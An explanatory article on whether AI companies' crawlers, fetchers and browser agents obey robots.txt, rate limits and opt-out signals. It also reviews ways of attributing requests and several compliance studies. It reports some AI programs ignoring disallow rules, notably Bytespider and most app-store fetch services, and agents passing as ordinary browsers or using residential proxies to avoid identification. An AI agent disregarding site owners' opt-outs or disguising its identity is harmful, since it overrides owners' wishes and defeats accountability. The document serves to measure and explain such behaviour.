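# Do AI crawlers and agents obey robots.txt, rate limits and opt-out signals?

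## What robots.txt asks for, and which programs it addresses

Robots.txt is a plain text file at the root of a website in which the site's owner asks automated programs to stay away from some or all of its pages. A program that follows the convention requests this file first, finds the lines that apply to it and skips the addresses they list. Website owners have used robots.txt since 1994, at first to keep early web robots from overloading their servers and later mostly to steer search engines. Since 2023, many have also used it to turn away AI companies' programs, which collect text for training, build search indexes and look up pages for users. The file cannot stop a program that ignores it, so people have to measure whether AI programs comply. Their results depend on how they interpret the file and which programs they think it addresses.

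In 1993 and 1994, some web robots swamped servers with requests or fetched the same files repeatedly, while others got caught in endless trees of generated pages or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting votes. Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, proposed robots.txt as a remedy in February 1994, and members of a robots mailing list agreed on it on 30 June. Their text, preserved as The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), states that the convention is "not enforced by anybody" and does not guarantee that every robot will use it. But on 3 July, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE*, a mailing-list message, that most robots then in operation already used the method or had promised to.

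The robots.txt rules are formally called the Robots Exclusion Protocol. Koster wrote a stricter draft of them in 1996 for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, but the draft lapsed. Developers interpreted the rules somewhat differently for 25 years, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). Google and Koster submitted a new draft that year, and the IETF published the result as RFC 9309 in September 2022 (Rijo, *Explaining robots.txt*, 2026).

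Even after standardisation, the robots.txt rules remain a soft norm, meaning that people follow them by choice and the protocol has no built-in means of enforcement. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (the text of RFC 9309), by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, says that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". Its many capitalised MUSTs only define what a crawler has to do to count as following the protocol, and don't oblige anyone to follow it. Koster and colleagues refer owners who need real access control to measures such as passwords, and warn that a robots.txt file makes the paths it lists public. An operator can still treat the request as binding on itself. John Mueller of Google, quoted by Rijo, called the file "pretty much as absolute as possible" when describing how Google's search crawler handles it.

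### An example file, line by line

The file below is invented, but its lines are of common types.

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/index.html
Crawl-delay: 10
```

The lines form two groups, each starting with the names of the programs it addresses. GPTBot is OpenAI's training crawler. CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, whose web archive AI developers have used as training data. A crawler looks for its own name in the file, ignoring capitals. The same name should appear in its user-agent string, the label a program sends with each request. The program's operator chooses both the name and the string. Because every path begins with a slash, "Disallow: /" covers every address on the site except robots.txt itself.

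The asterisk group applies to every program that the file does not name. ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, has no group of its own here, so it falls under this one. If the owner added a group for ClaudeBot with the single rule "Disallow: /drafts/", the file would then allow ClaudeBot to fetch the whole archive, perhaps unintentionally, because a crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group.

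Suppose ClaudeBot is about to fetch /archive/index.html. Both the disallow rule and the allow rule match that address, and under RFC 9309 the longer match applies. The allow path has 19 characters and the disallow path has 9, so ClaudeBot may fetch the page but not the rest of the archive. (In a tie, the allow rule should apply.) An older program would have skipped the page. The 1994 text had no allow line, and *A Method for Web Robots Control* (Koster, 1996) told robots to use the first match in the file, which here is the disallow rule.

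Crawlers may keep a copy of robots.txt, but they should not normally rely on it for more than 24 hours. The 1996 draft set a default of seven days. Because of this caching, a request for a page that the owner disallowed this morning doesn't prove that the crawler ignores the file, and anyone who tests crawlers by editing the file has to wait at least a day before counting violations.

When a server does not deliver robots.txt, what a crawler may do under RFC 9309 depends on the status code the server returns. A code from 400 to 499 indicates a problem with the request, such as a page that does not exist (404) or access that the server refuses (401 and 403), and the crawler may then access anything on the site. A code from 500 to 599 means that the server itself failed, and the crawler must assume that everything is off limits. If the server failure lasts a long time, for example 30 days,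 the crawler may treat the file as missing.

That makes sense for a 404, since an owner who has written no file has expressed no wishes. It makes less sense for a 403, where the server has refused the crawler's request and the crawler may treat the refusal as permission to fetch everything else. Google (2023) warned site owners that its crawler treats a robots.txt file served with a 4xx code (except 429) as if it did not exist, so it ignores any rules in the file. In 1996, Koster had instead recommended that robots treat a site that returns 401 or 403 as completely restricted.

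The last line of the example, the crawl-delay, is a request that crawlers wait ten seconds between requests. RFC 9309 does not define crawl-delay, but it allows crawlers to interpret extra lines. Rijo notes that Google ignores crawl-delay and that Bing has documented support for it since 2009. Common Crawl says that CCBot respects it. Crawlers that honour the line can interpret it differently: Yandex treats the number as the wait between visits, while Bing treats it as the length of a window within which it visits once.

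A site can also ask a client to slow down while it is making requests. Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, defined code 429, "Too Many Requests", which a server may send with a Retry-After header stating how long to wait. In their example, a site allows 50 requests an hour and tells the client to wait 3,600 seconds. They left each server to decide how to identify clients and count requests. The server refuses that one request, but whether to slow down afterwards is up to the client. Google says its crawlers treat a 429 as a sign of overload, slowing down temporarily and speeding up again once the server responds normally. Under a literal reading of RFC 9309, however, a crawler that receives a 429 for robots.txt itself may fetch anything, because the standard allows this after any 4xx response.

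### Four kinds of program

AI companies use programs for several jobs, and the job affects what a site can reasonably ask of a program through robots.txt. A training crawler, such as GPTBot or ClaudeBot, collects pages in bulk to train AI models. A search crawler, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, collects pages for a search index, including indexes used to produce AI answers. A user-triggered fetcher, such as ChatGPT-User, requests a page because a person has just asked an assistant something. A browser agent is an AI system that operates an ordinary web browser to carry out a task for a user, such as comparing prices or filling in a form.

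Training and search crawlers are close to the robots that the mailing list described in 1994, which were programs that traverse many pages by following links. They visit sites on their operators' schedule and can easily read robots.txt first. The main difficulty for site owners is that the file addresses programs rather than purposes, so an owner who objects only to training has to know which names belong to training crawlers. That may change in early 2027, when Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, expects a shared line on AI training to arrive.

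It is less clear whether robots.txt covers user-triggered fetchers. Google defines a crawler as a program that automatically discovers and scans websites, and a fetcher as one that typically makes a single request on behalf of a user. The user could have typed the address into a browser, and browsers do not consult robots.txt. RFC 9309 can support either side. It calls crawlers "automated clients", which fetchers are, but its example of a crawler is a search engine's, which follows links from page to page, and its other example of a client is a browser displaying a page. According to Fox, most operators of these fetchers have chosen the reading that favours them and do not apply robots.txt to them.

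The operators' argument has some merit, but less than it may seem. A fetch puts the same load on the server whoever prompted it, and a popular assistant can make a great many fetches. Load is also no longer site owners' only complaint, because a reader who gets the answer from an assistant may never visit the site. But an owner who closed a site to all robots in 2010 had no view about assistants, so applying that rule to them would also be guesswork.

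Robots.txt starts to fail with browser agents. The file matches rules to programs by name, but an agent in an ordinary browser may send only the browser's own user-agent string, which leaves the site owner no name to write a group for. Some agents do have names, such as Google-Agent, which Google classes with its user-triggered fetchers, according to PPC Land's *google agent joins the crawler list*. Even when an agent has a name, a disallow rule can only list addresses to avoid. An owner can ask an agent to keep away from a checkout page, but cannot allow it to view the page while asking it not to place an order. This limitation matters because browser agents routinely press buttons, and robots that set off scripts with side effects were among the original complaints of 1994.

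### How many sites refuse AI programs

Counting the sites that turn AI programs away is difficult, even though robots.txt files are public. For a November 2026 census, AnswerIndex, a project that measures how websites treat AI crawlers, requested robots.txt from the top 10,000 sites in the Tranco popularity ranking and worked out whether each file closed the site to each of 14 AI programs. The first edition of AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026) gave the share of sites blocking GPTBot as 25.2%, which the project corrected to 16.8% four days later.

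The count changed because AnswerIndex reclassified 715 sites, not because the files had changed. The servers at these sites had answered the request for robots.txt with a 401 or 403, and AnswerIndex had counted each site as disallowing all 14 programs. Under RFC 9309, a crawler may treat such a site as having no restrictions. AnswerIndex therefore removed the 715 sites from the count and now lists them separately, as neither blocking nor allowing any of the programs.

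| Program | First published (7,083 sites) | Restated (6,368 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| CCBot | 26.1% | 17.8% |
| GPTBot | 25.2% | 16.8% |
| OAI-SearchBot | 16.2% | 6.7% |

The same 715 sites had inflated every row, so the correction lowers the figures by a larger proportion for programs that fewer sites block. GPTBot's figure falls by a third and OAI-SearchBot's by more than half. The mistake had hidden much of the difference between training and search. On the restated figures, between 14.3% and 17.8% of sites disallow each training crawler, and no search crawler or user-triggered fetcher exceeds 9.8%. The correction also removes a small rise in blocking, of 0.2 to 0.4 points, that the first edition reported for every program in the six days since the previous census. That rise came mainly from 21 more sites that had begun refusing the request. On the restated figures, no program moved by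 more than 0.2 points.

The first count had some basis, since it matches what Koster advised in 1996. But a 403 sent to AnswerIndex's program is weak evidence of what the same server would send to GPTBot, and even weaker evidence of what the owner has written in robots.txt. Seven sites that refused the request on 19 November served a readable file on 25 November. Six of those files allowed all 14 programs and one disallowed them all. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that counting refusals as blocks would often get the written policy wrong. The restated figures may miss some blocking, since some of the 715 may well be refusing AI programs at the server, which is a firmer step than asking them to stay away.

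A count from the same autumn by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, is harder to reconcile with AnswerIndex's. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* covered 11,100 popular landing pages and found that 39.9% of sites were closed to well-behaved AI crawlers. That includes 12.7% that name at least one AI crawler in a disallow rule and another 27.2% that block all robots through the asterisk group. The two projects' figures for named rules are fairly close. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 8.4% of all sites in its sample disallow GPTBot by name, and AnswerIndex's 16.8% of readable files is about 11% of all 10,000 sites, asterisk rules included.

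The gap is in the asterisk group. Zyte could read 8,419 files, so its 27.2% amounts to more than a third of them. A site-wide ban in that group would also block OAI-SearchBot unless the file made an exception for it, and only 1.7% of Zyte's sites explicitly allow that crawler. But AnswerIndex found that only 6.7% of readable files block OAI-SearchBot. Both samples consist of very popular sites, so the gap seems more likely to come from disagreement about which lines amount to a site-wide ban than from differences between the samples. AnswerIndex's figures are safer to use because it states that it follows RFC 9309's group-selection rules and publishes its result for every site.

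Industries also differ widely in how often they refuse AI crawlers. Zyte found that 64% of newspaper sites name at least one AI crawler in a disallow rule, compared with 3% or less in logistics, insurance and public utilities. Of AnswerIndex's readable files, 82.2% leave the site open even to CCBot, the most widely refused of the 14 programs. A crawler that never read robots.txt would therefore break no site-wide ban at most popular sites, so the absence of violations there is poor evidence that it reads the file.

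## How a request is traced to the organisation that sent it

A request for a disallowed page is evidence against an AI company only if that company sent it, and a web server can't directly identify who operates the programs that visit it. A typical log entry contains the time, the page requested, the sender's internet address and the user-agent string. Attributing a request to an organisation means inferring who sent it from these traces. The methods range from reading the name in the user-agent string, which anyone can fake, to checking a cryptographic signature, which takes a secret key to produce.

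### Names, networks and addresses

The user-agent string is the easiest evidence to use but the weakest, because the sender writes it. Anyone can label a request "GPTBot". Many sites give well-known crawlers more access, so impostors have a reason to use their names. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program posing as Googlebot may avoid a ban for longer. The string can also be a problem for honest operators. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that an operator whose agent runs in Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, may want the agent to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, but also want sites to recognise the agent.

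The internet address is harder to fake, because the server sends the page to that address and a sender using somebody else's would not receive it. Every address belongs to a network with an autonomous system number (ASN), which anyone can look up. The ASN identifies the network's owner, but that is often a cloud company. In the logs that Kim and colleagues collected from Duke University's websites, 99.76% of the traffic under GPTBot's name came from a Microsoft network, but any other customer's program on that network would have the same ASN. The ASN is more useful for spotting possible spoofing. Kim and colleagues suspected it when a bot with over 90% of its traffic on one network also appeared on others, though this test flagged AhrefsBot, a marketing company's crawler, on a network that bears Ahrefs's own name.

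Some operators publish the IP addresses that their crawlers use. A request with the right name and a listed address very probably came from the operator's own machines. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, identified crawlers this way where they could. Where a company published no list, they looked for other people's reports of the same name coming from the same small block of addresses. Of the nine AI crawlers that visited their test sites unprompted, only ClaudeBot and ByteDance's Bytespider had no published list. Across the whole study, companies published lists for only 9 of the 21 AI crawler names in 2024–25. OpenAI, Amazon and Meta published them, while Anthropic, ByteDance and Perplexity did not, though some may have changed their practice since.

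A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match, because the sender may be an impostor or the operator may be using a machine it has not listed. Lists also suit large companies better than small ones. Meunier and Major say that buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and that little links the published list to the operator when the addresses are rented from a cloud platform.

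Reverse DNS lookup can do a similar job without a list. DNS is the system that links domain names to internet addresses. The site looks up the name registered for the visitor's address, such as crawl-12.bot.example. Whoever controls the address could have entered any name there, so the site then looks up crawl-12.bot.example and checks that it leads back to the same address. Only the owner of bot.example can make this second lookup succeed, so a match proves that the owner vouches for the address. A legitimate program on a rented server or a home connection may have no such record, so a failed check proves little.

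### Fingerprints

Names and lists cannot identify a program that presents itself as an ordinary browser, so researchers look at how its software behaves. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it first sends the encryption methods and options it supports. Which ones it sends, and in what order, depend on the software. A script on the page can then collect browser details such as fonts and screen size.

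In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six AI web agents, older scraping tools and ordinary browsers visit test sites, and analysed 1,383 visits. They found 21 connection fingerprints. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, had one that no other tool shared. But Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent OpenClaw, which controlled Chrome on the researchers' own computers, shared connection fingerprints with a person using Chrome, because Chrome made the connection in each case.

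How well the network identified an agent also varied. ChatGPT Agent's requests always came from one network, while those from two other agents, the cloud version of Browser Use and Skyvern, came from 35 and 34 networks respectively. The companies behind both advertise routing through residential proxies, which relay traffic over home internet connections. An agent running on its user's computer has the user's IP address.

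Finer details, such as typing and mouse movements, can still distinguish the agents. In *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in forums on a test site. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise each agent and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong and missed identifications. Using browser details alone, the classifier scored about 0.8, partly because three agents produced identical fingerprints on the same computer. Using typing, scrolling and mouse movements, it scored above 0.99. For example, ChatGPT Agent pasted its text instead of typing it, and Manus left about 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes.

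The 0.99 is probably optimistic for a real site, because the training and test visits came from the same tasks and test set-ups. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that future agents may behave more like people. The method also works only on visitors that type or scroll, so it cannot identify a crawler that just downloads the page's text. A fingerprint identifies software rather than an organisation. Browser Use is open source, so recognising it doesn't show who was running it.

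### Canary pages

A canary page contains a string that appears nowhere else. If a chatbot later repeats the string, somebody fetched the page and its text reached the chatbot, whatever name the visitor gave. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, tested the AI search company Perplexity this way, using newly registered domains.

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to find out which visit supplied the text. The researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks in its text. The server filled the blanks differently for every visitor, treating each combination of user-agent string and ASN as one visitor. One might read that Alice came from New York, another that she came from Los Angeles. After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites and compared the answers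 with their record of which visitor received which version.

They traced text for 18 of the chatbots. Six of these, including xAI's Grok and Moonshot AI's Kimi, repeated details that the server had given to visitors with ordinary browser names. Anyone searching the server's logs for AI companies' bot names would have missed those visits.

By the researchers' count, ten of the 18 chatbots repeated text served to a search engine's crawler. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, repeated text served to the crawler of Brave, a separate search company. A canary therefore identifies the visit that supplied the text in an answer, but the chatbot's own company may not have made that visit. If a site allows Brave's crawler and disallows ClaudeBot, its text can appear in Claude's answers without anyone breaking the site's robots.txt rules.

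False matches are possible because a chatbot may invent a detail that happens to fit. Seiden and colleagues ignored any match that rested on a single detail and put the chance of two accidental matches at around one in a million. That figure is for one particular visitor, but the average site had 592, and ten blanks make 45 possible pairs. If a chatbot invented all ten answers, picking evenly from the smallest pool of values the researchers used (4,761), the chance of a false match with any visitor would be about 592 × 45 ÷ 4,761², or 0.1% per site, which is low but much higher than one in a million.

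Missed matches are the bigger weakness. A chatbot may have access to a page without repeating the planted details, so the other four companies may still have obtained the text even though their chatbots did not repeat those details.

### Signed requests: Web Bot Auth

All these methods leave the site to work out who is visiting, whereas Web Bot Auth lets a bot's operator prove its identity. Meunier (2025), of Cloudflare, announced early drafts to the HTTP group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on 14 May 2025. An IETF working group has since adopted the proposal, and Meunier and Major, who works at Google, published the current version on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft and may change before it becomes a standard.

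The method relies on a pair of keys. A signature made with the private key passes a check against the matching public key, and nobody can feasibly produce such a signature without the private key. The process has five steps:

1. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, normally at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent signs selected parts with the private key. These include the name of the site it is visiting, the location of the directory, the time of signing and an expiry time.
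3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which hold the directory's location, the list of signed parts and the signature.
4. The site, or a service that filters its traffic, fetches the directory unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the key that the request refers to.
5. It checks the signature against that key and the request it received, and checks that the signature has not expired.

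An invented request from a crawler whose operator owns crawler.example could look like this, with the key's identifier and the signature shortened:

```
GET /archive/index.html HTTP/1.1
Host: news.example
Signature-Agent: bot="https://crawler.example"
Signature-Input: bot=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="bot");
    created=1796464800;expires=1796465100;
    keyid="k7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
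Signature: bot=:9fTz...:
```

The two long numbers are times in seconds, and they make this signature valid for five minutes. "@authority" stands for the site's name and "@path" for the page. An impostor can copy the line that points to crawler.example, but cannot give a new request a signature that matches the key published there.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from crawler.example signed those parts of the request. To decide which rules apply, the site still has to know which company owns the domain and which name in robots.txt belongs to it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that the signature also doesn't prove an AI model is involved, since a simple script can use the same identity.

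A request with a valid signature may also come from somebody other than the organisation it identifies. Somebody who obtains a signed request can resend it until the signature expires, and if the signature covers only the site's name, it will be valid for any page on that site. Meunier and Major therefore recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours and encourage operators to sign the page's path as well. If somebody steals the private key, the operator can remove the public key from its directory, but sites may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the directory.

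A larger limitation for compliance research is that signing is optional. According to Meunier and Major, a site that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender". An operator can sign all of its declared crawler's requests and send others unsigned. Researchers can use signatures to attribute violations in signed requests to the operator and to clear it of violations that impostors committed, but not to show that it has no other crawlers.

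Few agents appear to sign their requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 AI agents published in February 2026, found that only ChatGPT Agent did. Six of the 30 used Chrome-like user-agent strings together with home or local IP addresses. Other agents may have started signing since then, but Meunier and Major wrote as recently as September that most web requests carry no signature.

Checking is easier to spread because one service can do it for many sites. Cloudflare recognises registered bots through its Verified bots programme and signed traffic through its Signed agents programme. About 23% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026, according to figures cited by Fayolle and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report that companies selling bot detection have also begun implementing Web Bot Auth. Signing appeals to small operators mainly because it costs less. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking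 on the Web* (2026), a study of how websites treat AI agents, recommends signed requests because they would let any operator prove its identity without owning a range of addresses.

### False and missed violations

Most compliance studies have to work with unsigned requests, and the simplest ones sort them by name. Suppose that a company runs an obedient bot, that impostors use the bot's name, and that the company also crawls without a name. A site receives these requests:

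| Real sender | Name in the request | Requests | To disallowed pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The bot's name | 9,700 | 0 |
| Impostors | The bot's name | 300 | 300 |
| The company | An ordinary browser's | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A study that identifies senders by name alone counts 10,000 requests from the bot, of which 300 break the rules, and reports a violation rate of 3%. Other senders made those 300 requests under the bot's name, so the bot's true rate is zero. The study also misses the company's 2,000 unnamed requests, all of which break the rules. The company sent 11,700 requests in total, 9,700 named and 2,000 unnamed, so its true violation rate is about 17%.

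Checking addresses fixes only one of these errors. If the researchers discard the 300 requests that came from unlisted addresses, the reported rate falls from 3% to zero. That rate is correct for the bot but less accurate for the company than 3% was. Checking the sample can't find the unnamed requests because they were never in it.

Impostors can also make a bot look better than it is. If a real bot sends 3,000 requests and 300 of them break the rules, its violation rate is 10%. If impostors send another 7,000 requests under its name, all for permitted pages, the study would again report 3%. From that figure alone, a reader cannot tell whether the bot is obedient and has a few badly behaved impostors, or is disobedient and has many harmless ones.

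Studies that identify bots by name therefore measure only the programs that identify themselves and anyone borrowing their names, which can leave out much of a site's traffic. In Kim and colleagues' main dataset, visitors with recognised bot names accounted for about 42% of sessions, and the rest were an unknown mixture of people and programs. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, a commercial index covering more than 5,000 websites, reports that bots follow robots.txt 98.5% of the time. That figure can include only visitors the company has recognised as bots, so a crawler that passes for a person would not lower it.

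## The San Diego and Chicago study of which AI crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago tested whether AI programs obey robots.txt by building a website, disallowing the programs in that file and logging what they did. The test ran from September 2024 to March 2025, and the researchers presented the results at the Internet Measurement Conference in October 2025. Most of the big companies' crawlers that visited obeyed robots.txt, but most of the smaller services that fetch pages for AI apps never requested the file. The researchers also tested whether blocking crawlers works better than relying on robots.txt, and surveyed artists about their use of such tools.

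### Six months of waiting

The researchers built two small websites with text, images and links. The first site's robots.txt disallowed all robots from the whole site with a wildcard (*) rule. The second site's robots.txt disallowed AI programs individually by name. The names came from Dark Visitors, an industry list of crawlers. Of the list's 24 AI names, 21 belonged to actual crawlers. The other three, such as Google-Extended, exist only for site owners to use in robots.txt. The researchers linked to both sites from their own web pages and waited for crawlers to find them.

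A crawler that obeyed these files would request only robots.txt, so the results are easier to interpret than logs from a site open to most crawlers.

Nine of the 21 crawlers came without prompting. The table compares their operators' documented promises with what they did.

| Program | Operator | Promise to obey robots.txt | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | Obeyed |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | Obeyed |
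| CCBot | Common Crawl | Yes | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | Obeyed |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | Obeyed |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | Yes | Obeyed |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | None found | Obeyed |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | None found | Read the file and ignored it |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | Came once without reading the file, but obeyed in a later test |

The result for OAI-SearchBot is the least certain. The paper's text counts it among the seven crawlers that obeyed, but the table leaves its result blank, and in a July 2025 talk Liu and colleagues did not list it among the crawlers that visited.

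The other 12 crawlers never visited, so the study could not test them. Operators had promised that four of these would obey robots.txt: FacebookBot, Kangaroo Bot, omgili and PerplexityBot. Meta's documentation says that a fifth, Meta-ExternalFetcher, may bypass robots.txt. The researchers found no statement either way for the remaining seven.

Of the crawlers that visited, only ChatGPT-User may have broken its operator's promise. The researchers had not prompted the visit, so it is hard to explain. They confirmed that it came from an OpenAI IP address, which makes an impostor unlikely. Somebody else may have given ChatGPT the site's URL, but that would not explain why the crawler skipped robots.txt.

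Bytespider is the clearest case of disobedience, since it requested robots.txt and then ignored it. Fortune (2024) had reported the same behaviour in October, along with scraping at 3,000 times ClaudeBot's rate. Fortune also said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bots did not respect robots.txt, but GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed it on the test sites. The test is better evidence for those two bots, at least on small sites, because the researchers controlled the robots.txt files and checked where the requests came from.

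More recent figures for Bytespider seem to conflict. Known Agents' *What is Bytespider?* puts its compliance at 95.7% as of 8 November 2026. PPC Land cites research by TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, which found that in the first half of 2026 Bytespider reached disallowed pages on close to half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt. Both could be right, because a single violation is enough to count a site against the crawler. If 4.3% of visits broke the rules at random, 16 visits would give a site an even chance of at least one violation. PPC Land also mentions site owners who say that Bytespider stops once it has fetched an updated file. A delay in fetching the file is less likely to explain the San Diego and Chicago result, since Bytespider had fetched it there.

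### How much the seven good results can bear

The paper gives no visit counts except for ChatGPT-User, which visited once. A crawler that ignored robots.txt on a quarter of its visits would still have about a 6% chance of obeying it ten times in a row. The results therefore show that seven crawlers can follow the file and did so when observed, but they don't provide a compliance rate for any of them.

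The sites were also new and small, with little that an AI company would want, so the study would miss any exceptions that crawler operators make for valuable sites. Kim and colleagues' larger experiment at Duke University used established sites with real traffic. Liu and colleagues warn that crawlers may behave differently at other times or in other countries. Their results also leave out any visits that AI companies made under ordinary browser names.

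The test files were also unusually simple. Each rule covered the whole site, and the second file gave every program its own group. Real files are messier, and Liu and colleagues describe one that a crawler can read in two ways:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Crawl-delay: 5

User-agent: GoogleBot
Allow: /
Disallow: /z/
```

A crawler that recognises the crawl-delay line reads three groups. The first blocks everyone from the whole site, and the last makes an exception for GoogleBot. Google's software ignores the crawl-delay line, so it groups the second asterisk with the GoogleBot line and applies the rules below to both. Under this reading, "Disallow: /" and "Allow: /" both apply to every crawler. Their paths are equally long, so the allow rule wins, and the whole site except /z/ is open to all.

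If an owner wrote this file to keep out everyone but Google, crawlers that interpret it as Google does would seem disobedient to the owner, even though they had followed the standard. The researchers also found mistakes, such as paths without a leading slash, in about 1% of the sites they studied. A crawler could obey both test files and still misread files like these.

Caching can cause similar confusion. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues noted that Meta-ExternalAgent was slow to pick up changes to robots.txt but still counted it as obedient.

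### Asking assistants to open a page

Waiting for visits doesn't work well with user-triggered fetchers, so in November 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT and Meta's AI assistant to open pages on the test sites. Both assistants' fetchers requested robots.txt first and, because it disallowed them, fetched nothing else.

Meta's documentation calls its fetcher Meta-ExternalFetcher, but the requests came from FacebookExternalHit and Meta-ExternalAgent. The researchers concluded that Meta used these two names both for its assistant and for collecting training data. A site owner could not have used the names to admit the assistant but refuse training.

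A test four months later had a different result for ChatGPT. Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, set up a site that allowed ChatGPT-User everywhere except in one directory. On 28 March 2025, they asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. According to their log, ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and then the disallowed page within the same second.

OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT-User between the two tests. Alternatively, the program may have obeyed bans on whole sites but not on single directories, or requested the page without waiting to process robots.txt. Neither study shows which explanation is correct. The November result is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has since changed its documentation to say that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User.

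### The crawlers behind AI apps

The worst results came from third-party apps in ChatGPT's store, some of which can fetch web pages through a server that OpenAI does not run. For example, when a user asks the app WebG to open a page, the app contacts mixerbox.com, which retrieves it. The website receives a request from mixerbox.com, not from OpenAI.

Liu and colleagues looked for such apps among the 5,000 most popular on GPTStore, an app directory. They used a script to ask each app, in two different wordings, to fetch a page from a site they controlled, then checked the server's log for a request. Several apps can rely on the same service, so the researchers grouped those that shared an internet address or a registered domain, which left 23 separate crawlers.

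Only one of the 23 requested robots.txt and obeyed it. Another had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly, a third usually didn't request it, and the other 20 never requested it. A program that never reads the file can follow it only by luck, so the small number of visits weakens the evidence less for these 20 than for the crawlers that obeyed.

The researchers conclude that most AI assistant crawlers do not respect robots.txt. That is true by number of crawlers, but a little-used app counts as much as ChatGPT. The two assistants from large companies both obeyed robots.txt in the same test, and they may well have fetched most of the pages that assistants visited at the time.

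A robots.txt file that names specific programs can also miss these services. A rule against ChatGPT-User doesn't cover mixerbox.com's crawler, which the site owner is unlikely to have heard of. The second test site named only the programs on the Dark Visitors list, so a visit from such a service would probably not have broken any rule.

### What blocking could and could not stop

A site can also refuse requests instead of relying on crawlers to stay away. Many sites leave this to a reverse proxy, a server that receives every request first and decides whether to pass it on. Cloudflare, which runs such a service, had recently introduced a "Block AI Bots" option that site owners could turn on with one click, but Cloudflare did not say which bots it covered.

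The researchers put their own site behind Cloudflare and sent it requests under the 24 AI names and 590 other crawler names, once with Cloudflare's blocking option off and once with it on. The option blocked 17 names, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Bytespider. It therefore stopped the one training crawler that had ignored robots.txt, at least when that crawler used its own name. But a comparison with the Dark Visitors list shows that the option missed nine of the 21 actual crawlers, including Meta-ExternalAgent, which collects training data. Site owners who switched it on had no easy way to know this. Elisa Luo, one of the researchers, called for providers to publish their lists of blocked crawlers, according to UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?*.

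A longer list would still have left gaps, because some companies use one crawler for several purposes. Googlebot collects pages for Google's search index, and Google can also use them to train AI. A proxy can only accept or refuse Googlebot's request, and refusing it may remove the site from Google's search results. To stay in search but opt out of training, the owner has to disallow Google-Extended in robots.txt. No crawler uses that name, so a proxy has nothing to block. Googlebot still downloads the page, and the owner has to trust Google not to train on it. Applebot and Applebot-Extended work similarly for Apple.

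Cloudflare has since announced in *Block AI Bots* that from 15 September 2026, every setting that blocks AI training would also block crawlers that combine training with search. Search Engine Journal reports that Cloudflare named Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot as examples. Blocking these crawlers would stop the download, but the site owner would risk losing search traffic.

In October 2024, the researchers measured how common blocking was by visiting the 10,000 most popular sites with an automated browser. The browser identified itself first as Chrome and then by two Anthropic names, Claudebot and anthropic-ai. About 15% of the sites refused it as Chrome, so the researchers could not test them. Another 1,433 sites, or 14% of the total, accepted it as Chrome but refused it under the Anthropic names. Only 35 of these also named the two programs in robots.txt, so a survey of robots.txt files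 alone would have missed nearly all of this blocking.

Liu and colleagues call the 14% a lower bound, because some of the sites they could not test may block AI crawlers too. But the figure may also include sites that were not targeting AI. The researchers did not test the sites using the name of an ordinary, non-AI bot, so they would have counted a site that refuses every visitor not identifying itself as a browser as one that blocks AI crawlers.

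They did make that check when estimating how many sites had switched on Cloudflare's option. If a site refused the Anthropic names, they tried two general automation tools to see whether it blocked all bots. Of the 1,875 Cloudflare sites with a clear result, 107 (5.7%) had the option on.

The researchers used the names of Anthropic's crawlers because the company had not published the crawlers' IP addresses. It now publishes them, according to Momentic's *AI user agents, bots and crawlers to watch (October 2026 update)* (2026), a marketing agency's guide. If sites now check addresses as well as names, a repeat of the test could wrongly count sites that refuse only impostors as blocking Anthropic.

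### Publishers and artists

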